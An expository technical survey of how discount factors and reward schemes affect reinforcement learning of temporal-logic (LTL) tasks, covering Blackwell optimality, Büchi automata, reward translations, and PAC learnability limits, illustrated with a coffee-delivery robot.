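Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks that end within a fixed number of steps H and give a reward of 1 only for final success. They showed that every Blackwell-optimal policy maximises the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, has the shortest average successful run. If a third route always reached the office at step 30, the robot would still take the one that gets there at step 20.

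Their proof expands the return around γ = 1. Write ε for 1 − γ. A success at step k earns (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is close to 1 − kε when ε is small. A policy that succeeds with probability p, at step L on average when it does succeed, therefore has a return of about

p(1 − εL),

with an error of at most the order of H²ε². If two policies differ in p, that difference stays the same size as ε shrinks, while the effect of length goes to zero. So success decides the comparison. If p is the same for both, only εL is left to separate them, and the shorter one wins.

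A time limit also makes it possible to bound the effect of discounting without knowing the transition probabilities. If every success comes within H steps, discounting reduces any policy's return by at most a fraction 1 − γᴴ, so a policy that maximises discounted return succeeds with probability at least γᴴ times the best possible. For H = 200 and γ = 0.99995, that is at least 99% of the best. The waiting-room argument does not apply, because a robot that is still waiting when time runs out has failed.

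### How close to 1 is close enough

Grand-Clément and Petrik call the point beyond which all discounted-optimal policies are Blackwell optimal the Blackwell discount factor. A designer might try to find it by raising γ until the robot's behaviour stops changing. That can mislead, because the same policy may be optimal at low values, lose its place, and become optimal again. One of their examples translates easily into rewards for arrival:

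- Policy A arrives at step 1 with probability 0.1 and at step 3 with probability 0.8.
- Policy B arrives at step 2 with probability 0.6.

They fail in all other cases. Policy A has the higher return when γ is below 1/4, policy B when it is between 1/4 and 1/2, and policy A again when it is above 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, with suitably chosen rewards, the policy with the higher return can switch any number of times, at any chosen values of γ.

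The last switch in the optimal policy can also occur at a γ extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of MDPs in which the agent can either do nothing or accept a small penalty to attempt a long chain of steps. Each step succeeds with probability 1/M, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. Reaching the end of the chain gives a reward of 1 forever. With n states, the agent should keep trying only if 1 − γ is less than about 1/Mⁿ⁻¹. For 21 states and a success probability of 1/2, 1 − γ must be less than about one in a million.

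They also prove a bound in the other direction, which gives a γ that is always high enough. To calculate it, the designer must know the number of states, the largest reward and a common denominator of all the transition probabilities. For 21 states, coin-flip transitions and rewards of at most 1, the bound requires 1 − γ to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Few learning algorithms would be useful with γ that close to 1.

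Estimating the probabilities from data does not fully solve the problem either, because the Blackwell discount factor can jump when a probability changes slightly. Boone and Tuynman (2025) note in *Towards Blackwell Optimality* that this discontinuity makes learning difficult. In the two-route example, if the short route succeeds with probability exactly 1, it is better at every γ and the threshold is 0. If it succeeds with probability 0.999999, the long route is Blackwell optimal and the threshold is above 0.9999999. The robot cannot determine which case it is in from any finite number of successful trips.

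### Finding γ by trial

When success is easy to measure, a designer can choose γ by measuring how it affects success. Ayoub and colleagues did this with language models that solve mathematics problems. Each token of reasoning (roughly a word or part of a word) counts as a step, and a correct answer after k tokens earns γᵏ. They first trained without discounting, which is possible because answers have a maximum length. Then they looked for the smallest γ that kept the same accuracy on the training problems. A bisection search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates, can find this value.

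On a set of grade-school problems, the mean response length of one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 218 to 170 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Results on harder problems varied more. Phi-4 gained ten percentage points on one competition set and lost about one on an olympiad set, with responses about a third shorter on both. For a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy, much as expected from the two-route calculation.

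When they applied γ to the entire response rather than only to the reasoning, accuracy on the grade-school problems fell by half a point to one point. The model sometimes left out formatting that the automatic checker required, or dropped zeros from long numbers. Each token took a time step, so discounting penalized necessary tokens as well as wasted ones.

This method works because a wrong answer shows up immediately and attempts are easy to repeat. It would be much less convincing for a robot whose failures are rare and expensive, because the designer would have to observe many accidents to tell whether a lower γ had made them more frequent.

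### The cost of patience

If a γ near 1 is safer, a user might simply set it to 0.999999. Alur, Bansal and colleagues report that practitioners similarly give a closely related parameter a large default value because the correct value depends on unknown probabilities.

Raising γ slows learning. In the known bounds that Allamigeon and colleagues summarise, the number of rounds a standard planning method needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), and the number of samples some model-free learning methods need grows with the cube of that quantity. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9993, the threshold when the short route succeeds 99 times in 100, multiplies these bounds by about 15 and 3,300. They are upper bounds, so the slowdown on a given task may be smaller. The difficulty is milder when the whole MDP is known, because linear programming can find an optimal policy in polynomial time even for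 the extreme discount factors that Grand-Clément and Petrik derive.

Discounting can be dropped by setting γ = 1, but the learner then needs another way to choose between acting and waiting. Suppose the robot is standing outside the office with the coffee and nothing can go wrong. At γ = 1, going in now and waiting a step before going in both have a value of 1, so a policy that picks any action with the highest value may wait forever and never deliver. With γ = 0.99, going in now is worth 0.99 and waiting one step first is worth about 0.98, so the policy goes in now.

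Palasamudram and colleagues don't use rewards. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and uses them to compute the chance of reaching the goal, merging groups of states in which the robot could remain forever. It works in stages, each with a smaller guess for the lowest transition probability in the environment. With probability 1, it eventually outputs only optimal policies, but it cannot signal when it has reached that point.

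### When speed is part of the task

Designers often want the preference for speed that we have so far treated as a side effect. Coffee that arrives after 20,000 steps is cold, but its delivery still fully satisfies F(c ∧ F o). Alur and colleagues consider promptness a desirable property of discounted specifications for this reason.

The discounted return can even be exactly a success probability. Suppose the person who ordered the coffee gives up with probability 1 − γ at each step. The chance that they are still waiting at step k is γᵏ, so a robot that maximises the discounted return maximises its chance of serving them. Alur, Bansal and colleagues use the same equivalence in a proof that replaces part of the discount with a small chance of moving to a state with no further reward. If people do give up at a rate of 1% per step, the short route is the right choice at γ = 0.99, provided a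 broken decoration is no worse than a missed delivery.

A designer without such a model can still choose γ by deciding how much lower a chance of success they would accept to avoid a given delay. If they would accept at most a 1% lower chance of delivery to save 100 steps, they should set γ to 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.9999. With this value the robot takes the long route, because saving 15 steps justifies only about a 0.15% lower chance of success.

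## Rewarding tasks that never end

The coffee task succeeds at a specific moment, so a reward machine can give a reward when the coffee is delivered. Many tasks have no such moment. For example, a robot that must keep returning to its charger has the task GF charger, which means that at every step, a visit to the charger is still to come. No finite trace can show whether the robot satisfies this, because however often it has charged so far, it could still keep returning forever or never return.

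The method for compiling LTLf formulas also fails here, because it turns each distinct remainder into a state, and the remainder of GF charger after any label is GF charger again. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation that tracks the inner formula, F charger, separately. Each time the robot reaches the charger, the automaton emits a signal and starts waiting for the next visit. The whole formula is true exactly when the automaton emits infinitely many signals.

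### Büchi automata and guessing

A Büchi automaton reads an infinite trace and accepts it if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. For GF charger ∧ G ¬d, three states are enough: "waiting", "charging" and "failed". Only "charging" is accepting. A label containing d moves the automaton to "failed", where it stays. Until then, the automaton moves to "charging" when the robot is at the charger and to "waiting" when it is not.

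This automaton is deterministic, but some formulas, including F G up for the pendulum task, have no deterministic Büchi automaton. Suppose F G up had one. If the pendulum stays up long enough, the automaton must visit an accepting state, because staying up forever would satisfy the formula. The pendulum can then fall once and stay up again until the next accepting visit. Repeating this gives a trace with infinitely many falls and infinitely many accepting visits, so the automaton accepts the trace even though the formula is false.

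A Büchi automaton can handle F G up if it is nondeterministic. It waits in a first state and can jump at any step to an accepting state, where it remains as long as the pendulum stays up. If the pendulum falls after the jump, the automaton moves to a dead end. It accepts a trace if at least one choice of when to jump keeps it in the accepting state forever.

When an MDP is combined with a nondeterministic automaton, the policy must choose among the automaton's transitions without knowing the future. Suppose a robot takes a lift that goes to floor a or floor b with equal probability and stays there. The formula F G a ∨ F G b is certain to be satisfied. If the automaton requires a choice between a and b at the first step, before the lift moves, that choice will be wrong half the time, so even the best policy in the product of the MDP and the automaton has an acceptance probability of only 1/2.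 An automaton that allows the choice to be postponed avoids this problem, because the policy can wait until the robot reaches its floor and then make the matching jump in the automaton.

The usual choice is therefore a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has two parts. The first has no accepting states, and in the second every label determines the next state. The only guesses are jumps from the first part to the second. This structure alone does not ensure that an agent can guess without reducing its chance of success, since an automaton that has to guess the floor immediately can also have it. But Abate and colleagues note that the standard translations produce automata whose guesses an agent can make without losing any probability of success. Such automata are called "good for MDPs", and they exist for every LTL formula.

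The product MDP pairs environment states with automaton states as before, but each jump becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state and leaves the robot where it is. A policy in the product thus decides both how to move and when to jump. A bad jump can make the automaton reject a trace that satisfies the formula. The acceptance probability may therefore be lower than the satisfaction probability, but never higher, and the two are equal for the best policy.

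In a finite product, if the policy takes one fixed action in each state, the run eventually enters a set of states and stays there, visiting each of them infinitely often. This final set, called a bottom strongly connected component, is accepting if it contains an accepting state and rejecting otherwise. The task is now to maximise the probability of ending in an accepting final set.

### Why paying for each visit goes wrong

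In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt to turn this into a reward for model-free learning, in which the agent does not estimate the transition probabilities. They used deterministic Rabin automata, whose richer acceptance condition lets them express every LTL formula. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets, each with a bad set and a good set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes the bad transitions only finitely often and the good ones infinitely often. The learner picks a pair and receives a positive reward for its good transitions and a larger penalty for its bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for some pair, with a high enough penalty and γ, every optimal policy does so.

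*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) refuted the claim with two small examples. The first is a two-by-two grid. A robot starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are good, and the diagonally opposite cell is forbidden. The action "rest" keeps the robot in place, and "go" moves it along the row with probability p or along the column with probability 1 − p. The task is to settle in either good cell and never enter the forbidden one. The robot can do this with certainty by choosing "go" once and "rest" from then on.

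However, the Rabin automaton has one pair for each good cell, and the learner must choose a pair in advance. If it is rewarded only for the first good cell, it has no reason to stay in the second, so it leaves and risks entering the forbidden cell. With p = 1/2, the learner goes straight to the rewarded cell half the time and returns to the start through the other good cell a quarter of the time. Its probability x of ending up in the rewarded cell therefore satisfies x = 1/2 + 1/4 · x. This gives x = 2/3 for either pair, although the learner could have satisfied the specification with probability 1.

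The other example needs no penalties and only one pair, so it also applies to Büchi automata. The robot chooses between a safe action that guarantees acceptance and a risky one that brings more frequent acceptance if it succeeds. If the risky action succeeds more than half the time, a learner that maximises average reward chooses it.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, calculate the returns in a similar example with a reward of 1 for each accepting visit. The safe action leads to an accepting visit every two steps, worth 1/(1 − γ²). The risky one leads to acceptance at every step with probability α, and otherwise to a dead end, so it is worth α/(1 − γ). The learner takes the risk if

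α > 1/(1 + γ).

At γ = 0.99 that is any α above about 0.503. By this expression the threshold depends on γ, although Voloshin and colleagues write that any α between 1/2 and 1 leads to the wrong choice whatever γ is. Raising γ fixed the example of the two routes to the office, but it makes this problem worse because the threshold falls towards 1/2. Even the Blackwell-optimal policy is wrong, because the reward measures how often acceptance happens, while the temporal-logic formula only requires that it happen infinitely often.

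### A small chance of leaving

Hahn and colleagues removed the effect of frequency by turning the task into a reachability problem. They used a limit-deterministic automaton with accepting transitions instead of accepting states, and added an exit state to the product. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it moves to the exit with a small probability r and otherwise continues. The learner then maximises its probability of ever reaching the exit.

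A run that takes k accepting transitions avoids the exit with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. If acceptance keeps happening forever, this goes to 0 and the run exits with probability 1, whether acceptance happens at every step or at every tenth. If it stops after k times, the run exits with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, which is at most kr. A policy's exit probability is therefore never below its acceptance probability, and it exceeds it by at most

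r × (the expected number of accepting transitions before the run reaches its final set).

For example, one policy might be certain to produce acceptance every 10 steps, while another has a 0.6 probability of producing it at every step and a 0.4 probability of never producing it. Their exit probabilities are 1 and 0.6 for every value of r, so the learner correctly chooses the first.

The remaining errors come from runs that look good for a while and then fail. Hahn and colleagues prove that these errors do no harm once r is small enough. This holds if r times the largest expected number of such temporary acceptances under any policy is less than the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. Both quantities depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so a designer cannot work out a safe r in advance, just as they cannot work out a safe γ for reaching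 a goal. But if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every r between 0 and 1 works, because a policy can be certain of exiting only if it cannot reach a rejecting final set.

A poor choice of r can still make learning fail in practice. In one of their 21 test models, the learner chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions all along it but ends in a rejecting set, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting set. In theory the second chain is better for every r. Yet if the first had 20 accepting transitions and r were 1/2, a run along it would miss the exit only about once in a million times, and no realistic amount of sampling would reveal the difference. In the experiment, with 20,000 training episodes per setting, Q-learning rated the chains as equal when r was large. Their program mixes equally rated actions, so it satisfied the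 task with probability 1/2. As r decreased, that probability jumped to 1.

Choosing at random among the actions tied for best also keeps a policy from getting stuck. Without discounting, a policy that always picks the same one may postpone acceptance forever, like the robot that waited outside the office at γ = 1.

### Two discount factors

The exit is equivalent to a form of discounting. If a run leaves an accepting state with probability r and receives a reward of 1 when it does, the state is worth r + (1 − r)V, where V is the value of continuing. Without the exit, a reward of r and a discount factor of 1 − r at that state give the same value.

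Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use this form and add a much weaker discount everywhere else. Their reason is that Q-learning may fail to converge to the right values without it. If all its estimates start at 1, for example, undiscounted updates never lower any of them. The scheme requires that, as both factors approach 1, the factor at non-accepting states does so much faster. One choice that meets this condition is:

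- at an accepting state, a reward of r and a factor of 1 − r;
- at any other state, a reward of 0 and a factor of 1 − r².

Consider again the policy that is certain of acceptance every 10 steps. Counted from an accepting state, its value V satisfies

V = r + (1 − r)(1 − r²)⁹ V,

because nine ordinary steps separate one accepting visit from the next. For the policy with acceptance at every step, the corresponding equation is V = r + (1 − r)V, so V = 1. Since this happens with probability 0.6, the gamble is worth 0.6 whatever r is. The last column of the table shows what the certain policy would be worth if the learner used 1 − r at every state.

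| r | Certain acceptance every 10 steps | Acceptance at every step, with probability 0.6 | Certain policy with 1 − r everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

At r = 0.1 the gamble has the higher value, so the learner chooses the wrong policy. It chooses correctly once r is below about 0.083. Reducing r does not help with a single factor, because the value of the certain policy approaches 1/10, the frequency of acceptance. With two factors that value approaches 1, because the discount between two accepting visits, about 9r², becomes negligible compared with the r that the learner applies at each visit.

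Bozkurt and colleagues prove that this holds in general. As the factors approach 1, the value of every policy approaches its probability of acceptance, and once they are close enough to 1, the optimal policy has the highest possible satisfaction probability. The proof shows that the steps before the final set and between accepting visits reduce the value of an accepted run less and less, while the rewards from temporary acceptances on a rejected run approach zero.

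The threshold again depends on the environment. If the gamble succeeded with probability 0.99, r would have to be below about 0.0011 and the discount factor at ordinary states above 0.99999. If the certain policy reached the charger only every 1,000 steps, r would have to be below about 0.0007 for that policy to beat even the gamble that succeeds with probability 0.6.

Bozkurt and colleagues ran experiments with a discount factor of 0.99 at accepting states and 0.99999 elsewhere, training for 100,000 episodes. A robot on a grid moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. In one task, it had to reach a safe cell and stay there without ever entering an unsafe one. The shortest route carried a 0.2 risk of entering an unsafe cell, and the learned policy took a detour that avoided this risk. The other task, set in a nursery, never ends. The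 robot must repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger, while staying out of a danger zone and notifying an adult if the baby wakes. The automaton for this task's formula has 47 states, and the product has 940.

### Setting one factor to exactly 1

If the factor at ordinary states should be as close to 1 as possible, it is tempting to set it to 1, and several later papers allow this. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show what can go wrong. The Bellman equation is the recursive relation between values that Q-learning uses to update its estimates. Xuan and colleagues give an example with three states. From the start, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the agent stays forever wherever it lands. The equations for these two states are

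V(accepting) = r + (1 − r) · V(accepting),
V(non-accepting) = V(non-accepting).

The first equation has only the solution 1, but any number solves the second. The true value of the dead end is 0, because the agent never earns anything there. But an estimate of 2 also satisfies the second equation, and with that estimate the agent chooses the dead end. Any discount factor below 1 would make 0 the only solution.

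They prove that the solution is unique and correct for a given policy if the factor is below 1, or if it equals 1 and the values in all rejecting final sets are fixed at 0. The second condition is easy to meet for dead ends in the automaton, such as "failed", because the designer can see them. It is harder to meet when the building itself traps the robot, for example behind a door that only opens one way, because the learner doesn't know in advance which parts of the environment have no way out. Starting every estimate at 0 helps when the values are stored in a table, because no reward ever raises the estimates in a rejecting set that no action leaves. With a neural network, those estimates may not stay at 0, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

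Voloshin and colleagues, among others, discount only at accepting visits. Their method, eventual discounting, gives the agent a reward of 1 at each such visit and applies γ there. Multiplying the return by 1 − γ gives a score between 0 and 1, the same score the two-factor scheme would give with r = 1 − γ and a factor of 1 elsewhere. The policy that is certain to reach an accepting state every 10 steps now scores 1 for every γ.

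They also bound the error for any given γ, whereas Bozkurt and colleagues prove only what happens in the limit. The policy that is optimal under eventual discounting has a satisfaction probability within

2 · log(1/γ) · m

of the best possible, where log is the natural logarithm and m is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that fail. If m is 50, then γ = 0.9999 guarantees a loss of at most 0.01.

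When m is large, γ must be very close to 1 for the bound to be useful. Suppose one patrol route past the robot's charger carries a 1 in 1,000 chance per lap of breaking something. A robot that keeps to this route is certain to violate G ¬d eventually, but only after about 1,000 visits on average. At γ = 0.99 this patrol scores 0.91. A robot that takes a single 10% risk at a narrow door and then patrols safely forever scores 0.90, so the learner learns the patrol that is certain to fail. At γ = 0.9999 that patrol scores only 0.09. For m = 1,000, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 only when γ is about 0.999995 or higher.

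In a finite environment, m is always finite, although the designer doesn't know its value. When there are infinitely many policies, as in continuous control, m can be infinite, which makes the bound vacuous. Voloshin and colleagues suspect that this is unavoidable for LTL in general without strong assumptions about the environment. A policy that fails only after an enormous number of successful laps looks the same as a good one over any practical period of observation.

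### What trains well in practice

All these schemes give rewards only at accepting visits, which may be rare. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, describe a cart-and-pole task whose automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one of these transitions gives a reward. SAC, a standard algorithm, learned nothing useful in any of five runs of 100 million steps. Their method replaces true-or-false labels with probabilities, so that a simulator can calculate how a small change in an action would change the reward. Algorithms that use this information found near-optimal policies within 20 million steps. The method needs a simulator that supports such calculations.

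Voloshin and colleagues extended the counterfactual experiences of CRM to limit-deterministic automata by adding the possible jumps. This clearly sped up learning in every environment they tried except a driving simulator. They could judge the final policies only by watching how the policies behaved, because they know of no way to compute satisfaction probabilities in continuous environments.

Abate and colleagues train a single policy that can follow new LTL formulas without retraining. The agent earns 1 at each accepting state and loses 1 when the automaton reaches a dead end. They use one fixed γ throughout instead of eventual discounting. They acknowledge that more elaborate discounting has better guarantees, but report that ordinary discounting provides a better training signal, probably because it rewards the agent for reaching the next accepting state sooner, which matters when training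 episodes are short.

Their results show that such agents can learn a great deal, but they don't show that the bias is harmless. For tasks that never end, they compare agents by the average number of accepting visits. By that measure, too, the 0.6 gamble beats certain acceptance every 10 steps, because it averages 0.6 visits per step rather than 0.1. An engineer who cares about the probability of success would have to measure it separately, such as by counting how many long test runs reach a dead end.

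Schemes with guarantees still have parameters that are hard to choose. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) considers existing methods impractical partly because it is unclear how to set the parameters that their optimality depends on. These methods also need a great many samples.

### Average reward in a single lifetime

The methods above learn in episodes, with the robot reset to a starting position after each one. Resetting is easy in a simulator, but a robot working in a building may have only one long, uninterrupted run. In *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kazemi, Perez and colleagues argue that long-run average reward suits this setting better than a discounted return. They give the first translation of omega-regular specifications to average reward that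 has formal guarantees.

It assumes that the environment is communicating, which means that the robot can get from any state to any other and so can recover from early mistakes. It also assumes that the formula is an absolute liveness specification, one that no finite beginning of a trace can violate. GF charger and F G up both qualify, because the robot can still satisfy them whatever has happened so far. G ¬d does not, because breaking one vase violates it permanently.

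Under these assumptions, rewarding each visit works for a task like GF charger. The best average reward is the same from every state, because the robot can always travel to wherever the best behaviour is possible. A policy that achieves this average from every state must keep visiting the charger in whichever final set it reaches, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1. There are no dead ends, so the gamble that ends in one 40% of the time cannot arise.

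The automaton for F G up creates a dead end of its own, because it cannot go back after a wrong guess even though the pendulum can swing up again. Letting the automaton start over would not be enough. The agent could then guess, collect rewards while the pendulum stays up, let it fall, and repeat this forever, so acceptance would occur infinitely often without the formula ever being true. Kazemi and colleagues construct a reward machine that keeps the product communicating and still leads to optimal policies.

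The longer version of this work, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, weakens the first assumption to weakly communicating environments, where the robot may be unable to return to some states. It also adds a second objective, so that among the policies that satisfy the formula with the highest probability, the learner can look for the one with the best average of some other reward, such as low energy use. In experiments without resets, the method reliably found optimal policies, including in cases where earlier methods failed because their products were not communicating.

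The restriction to absolute liveness excludes many safety requirements. A designer can turn any satisfiable formula φ into an absolute liveness specification by writing F φ, but this changes the task. G ¬d, for example, becomes F G ¬d, which requires only that the robot eventually stop breaking things, after any number of accidents. The 2024 optimality-preserving translation to average reward covers all of LTL, including G ¬d. But whatever the reward, a robot with a single lifetime violates G ¬d if it learns about vases by breaking one. For requirements like this, trial and error has to take place in a simulator or somewhere that people can restore after each attempt.

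## What a finite amount of training can guarantee

The methods for tasks that never end guarantee an optimal policy in the limit, either when some parameter is close enough to 1 or after infinite training. An engineer has to stop training eventually and deploy the robot, and would like to know how good the policy is at that point.

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning makes this guarantee precise. The user chooses a tolerable error ε and a tolerable risk δ. The algorithm takes N steps in the environment and outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's probability of satisfying the objective must be within ε of the best possible. An objective is PAC-MDP learnable if a single algorithm achieves this in every MDP, with N bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. The bound does not depend on the transition probabilities, so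 the user can calculate N before training.

Discounted rewards are learnable in this sense. Yang and colleagues proved, however, that an LTL formula is PAC-MDP learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H labels of any trace determine whether the formula is true. For example, "Deliver the coffee within 200 steps" is finitary, but F(c ∧ F o), G ¬d and GF charger are not.

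### Two environments that look alike

The proof uses two environments, in both of which a robot in state g has two actions. In the first, action a₁ takes it to the goal h with probability p, action a₂ takes it to a dead end q with probability p, and otherwise it stays in g. In the second, the two actions swap roles. The task is F h. Repeating the right action forever succeeds with probability 1, and repeating the wrong one fails with probability 1.

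The robot can tell the environments apart only if it leaves g at least once. The chance of this happening within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is 9.5% for p = 0.0001 and N = 1,000.

In the other 90.5% of cases, the algorithm has the same data in both environments and must treat them alike. Yet no policy is good in both. Whenever the robot leaves g, the action it took leads to h in one environment and to q in the other, so a policy's two satisfaction probabilities add up to 1. Without an informative transition, then, the algorithm has at most an even chance of a good policy in at least one of the environments. Its risk of failure there is at least half of (1 − p)ᴺ, and keeping this below δ requires

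N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.0001, that is about 16,100 steps.

A million training steps are plenty if p = 0.0001, but if p is 10⁻⁸, the chance of having seen anything is only 1%. The definition requires a single N that works for every p, and for any N there is a p so small that N steps are too few. Yang and colleagues show that this problem remains even if the algorithm can try any action in any state without having to reach that state first.

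Deadlines and discounting avoid the problem because they make rare transitions unimportant. If the robot must reach h within 200 steps and p is 0.0001, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.02 and the worst with probability 0, so a user who tolerates an error of 0.02 can accept either. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the returns differ by less than 0.01. Under F h, the right and wrong actions differ by 1 in success probability for any p above 0. Alur and colleagues describe this sensitivity to small changes in the transition probabilities as the obstacle that discounting the formula removes. However, a guarantee about a substitute objective does not apply to the original one. Yang (2025), in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, makes this point about reward functions in general. The robot that takes the short, risky route to the office at γ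 = 0.99 is an example.

### From one formula to all of them

Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved at about the same time that some safety specifications are not PAC-MDP learnable. The theorem of Yang and colleagues covers every formula individually. For any formula that is not finitary, they show that there is an infinite trace whose verdict can be changed by a different continuation after any number of steps. For G ¬d, the trace ∅, ∅, ∅, … satisfies the formula if it continues forever, but a single {d} at any point makes the formula false. The same trace works for F goal, which is false if the trace continues forever but becomes true if the goal appears.

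The proof then expands the two environments with chains of extra states and chooses the labels so that waiting produces this trace. One exit preserves whether the trace satisfies the formula, and the other reverses it. Satisfying the formula is then the same problem as reaching h, so the lower bound on N carries over.

For finitary formulas they prove the opposite by construction. The formula's automaton must accept or reject within H steps, so they give a reward of 1 for acceptance and apply an existing algorithm for tasks with a fixed time limit. The algorithm's bound on N contains a term in H⁴, so doubling H can multiply the number of steps by 16. The bound also depends on the size of the automaton. The definition permits this because the formula is fixed in advance, but a long formula can make N too large to be useful in practice.

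### How existing algorithms behave

Yang and colleagues also measured how the number of samples needed depends on p for algorithms that people use. They combined five ways of deriving rewards from LTL, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt and their colleagues, with three learning algorithms: Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning. They ran all 15 combinations in the two-action environment, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 steps of training. For each setting, they repeated the training until they could estimate the probability of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best.

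For every p, that probability rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as training got longer, and the rise came later for smaller p. They describe the number of steps needed to reach 0.9 as growing exponentially. Since they reduced p by a constant factor each time, this is compatible with growth in proportion to 1/p, which their lower bound requires. A gridworld with sticky cells, where the robot often fails to move, gave similar results.

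The experiments cannot prove that something is impossible, and all 15 algorithms learned good policies on the environments where they were given enough time. But a user does not know p, and so cannot tell which of the curves a new environment follows.

### Knowing the smallest probability

Suppose the designer knows a positive lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every transition that can occur. The two-action environment is then no longer a problem, because if an exit exists, the probability that the robot fails to see it in n attempts is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. For p_min = 0.001, about 3,000 attempts reduce this bound to 5%. According to Yang and colleagues, Brázdil and colleagues used this assumption for a PAC guarantee in 2014.

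The assumed probability of an exit must not be higher than the true one. If the designer assumes 0.001 and the true probability is 0.0001, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 attempts will include no exit, and the designer can't detect the mistake from the data. Assuming too low a probability is safe but makes training take longer.

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) makes a related assumption about time. Its algorithm has a sample bound that is polynomial in the sizes of the environment and the automaton and in a finite time horizon. Yang and colleagues interpret this horizon as the time until the environment settles into a steady state, which a user generally doesn't know.

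*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) defines such a time for policies that take one fixed action in each state of the product. The ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps within which the run visits every state of some final set twice with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever of these policies the robot follows. By then, we can tell from the robot's behavior so far what it will keep doing forever. In the two-action environment, T grows as p shrinks, so the bound depends on the unknown p through T.

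Their algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has k observations of a state-action pair, it assumes the pair leads to certain success. It repeatedly computes the best policy for this optimistic model and follows it for T steps. Either the policy is nearly as good as the model predicts, or the robot soon reaches a pair with fewer than k observations and gains another observation of it. Once the policy can reach only pairs with at least k observations within T steps, the algorithm stops, and with probability at least 1 − δ its policy is within 6ε of the best. The total number of steps is polynomial, growing roughly as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴.

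One of their experiments shows how much data and time this can take. In a small gridworld, the robot had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had only 12 states and 4 actions, T was 19, and they set ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. With these values, their formula requires about 71 million observations of each state-action pair. The program ran for 40 minutes to guarantee a probability within 0.3 of the best. They never saw it return a suboptimal policy, and in a second example far smaller values of k usually sufficed.

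A designer who knows p_min but not T can use their upper bound on T,

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the same gridworld, where the smallest probability is 0.2, this gives about 22 billion instead of 19. The bound has to allow for an environment in which the robot must make 12 unlikely moves in a row, which the gridworld doesn't require. So although either assumption is enough for the theorem, the two can give very different bounds in practice.

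*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee) uses a third quantity for reachability tasks, the expected conditional distance, which is roughly the average number of steps that successful runs take. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis) extends this approach to games between two opponents. A designer may find this average easier to estimate than the probability of the rarest event in a building.

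### Bounding the regret

A PAC guarantee concerns the policy at the end of training. One can also ask how much the robot loses along the way. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, define the regret after K episodes as

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K),

where v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy used in episode k. They call an algorithm regret-free if the average regret, R(K)/K, goes to zero. The robot may still lose something in every episode.

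Their algorithm also needs p_min, which it first uses to find out which transitions exist. This is enough to identify the accepting final sets, since whether a set of states can trap the robot depends only on which transitions are possible. The remaining task is to reach an accepting set while avoiding the non-accepting ones. In each episode the algorithm picks the most favourable model consistent with its data, follows the best policy for that model, and gives up at a deadline that grows slowly from episode to episode. They prove that the number of episodes that miss their deadline grows more slowly than K, as does the regret of the other episodes. Together they are of order √K, up to logarithmic factors.

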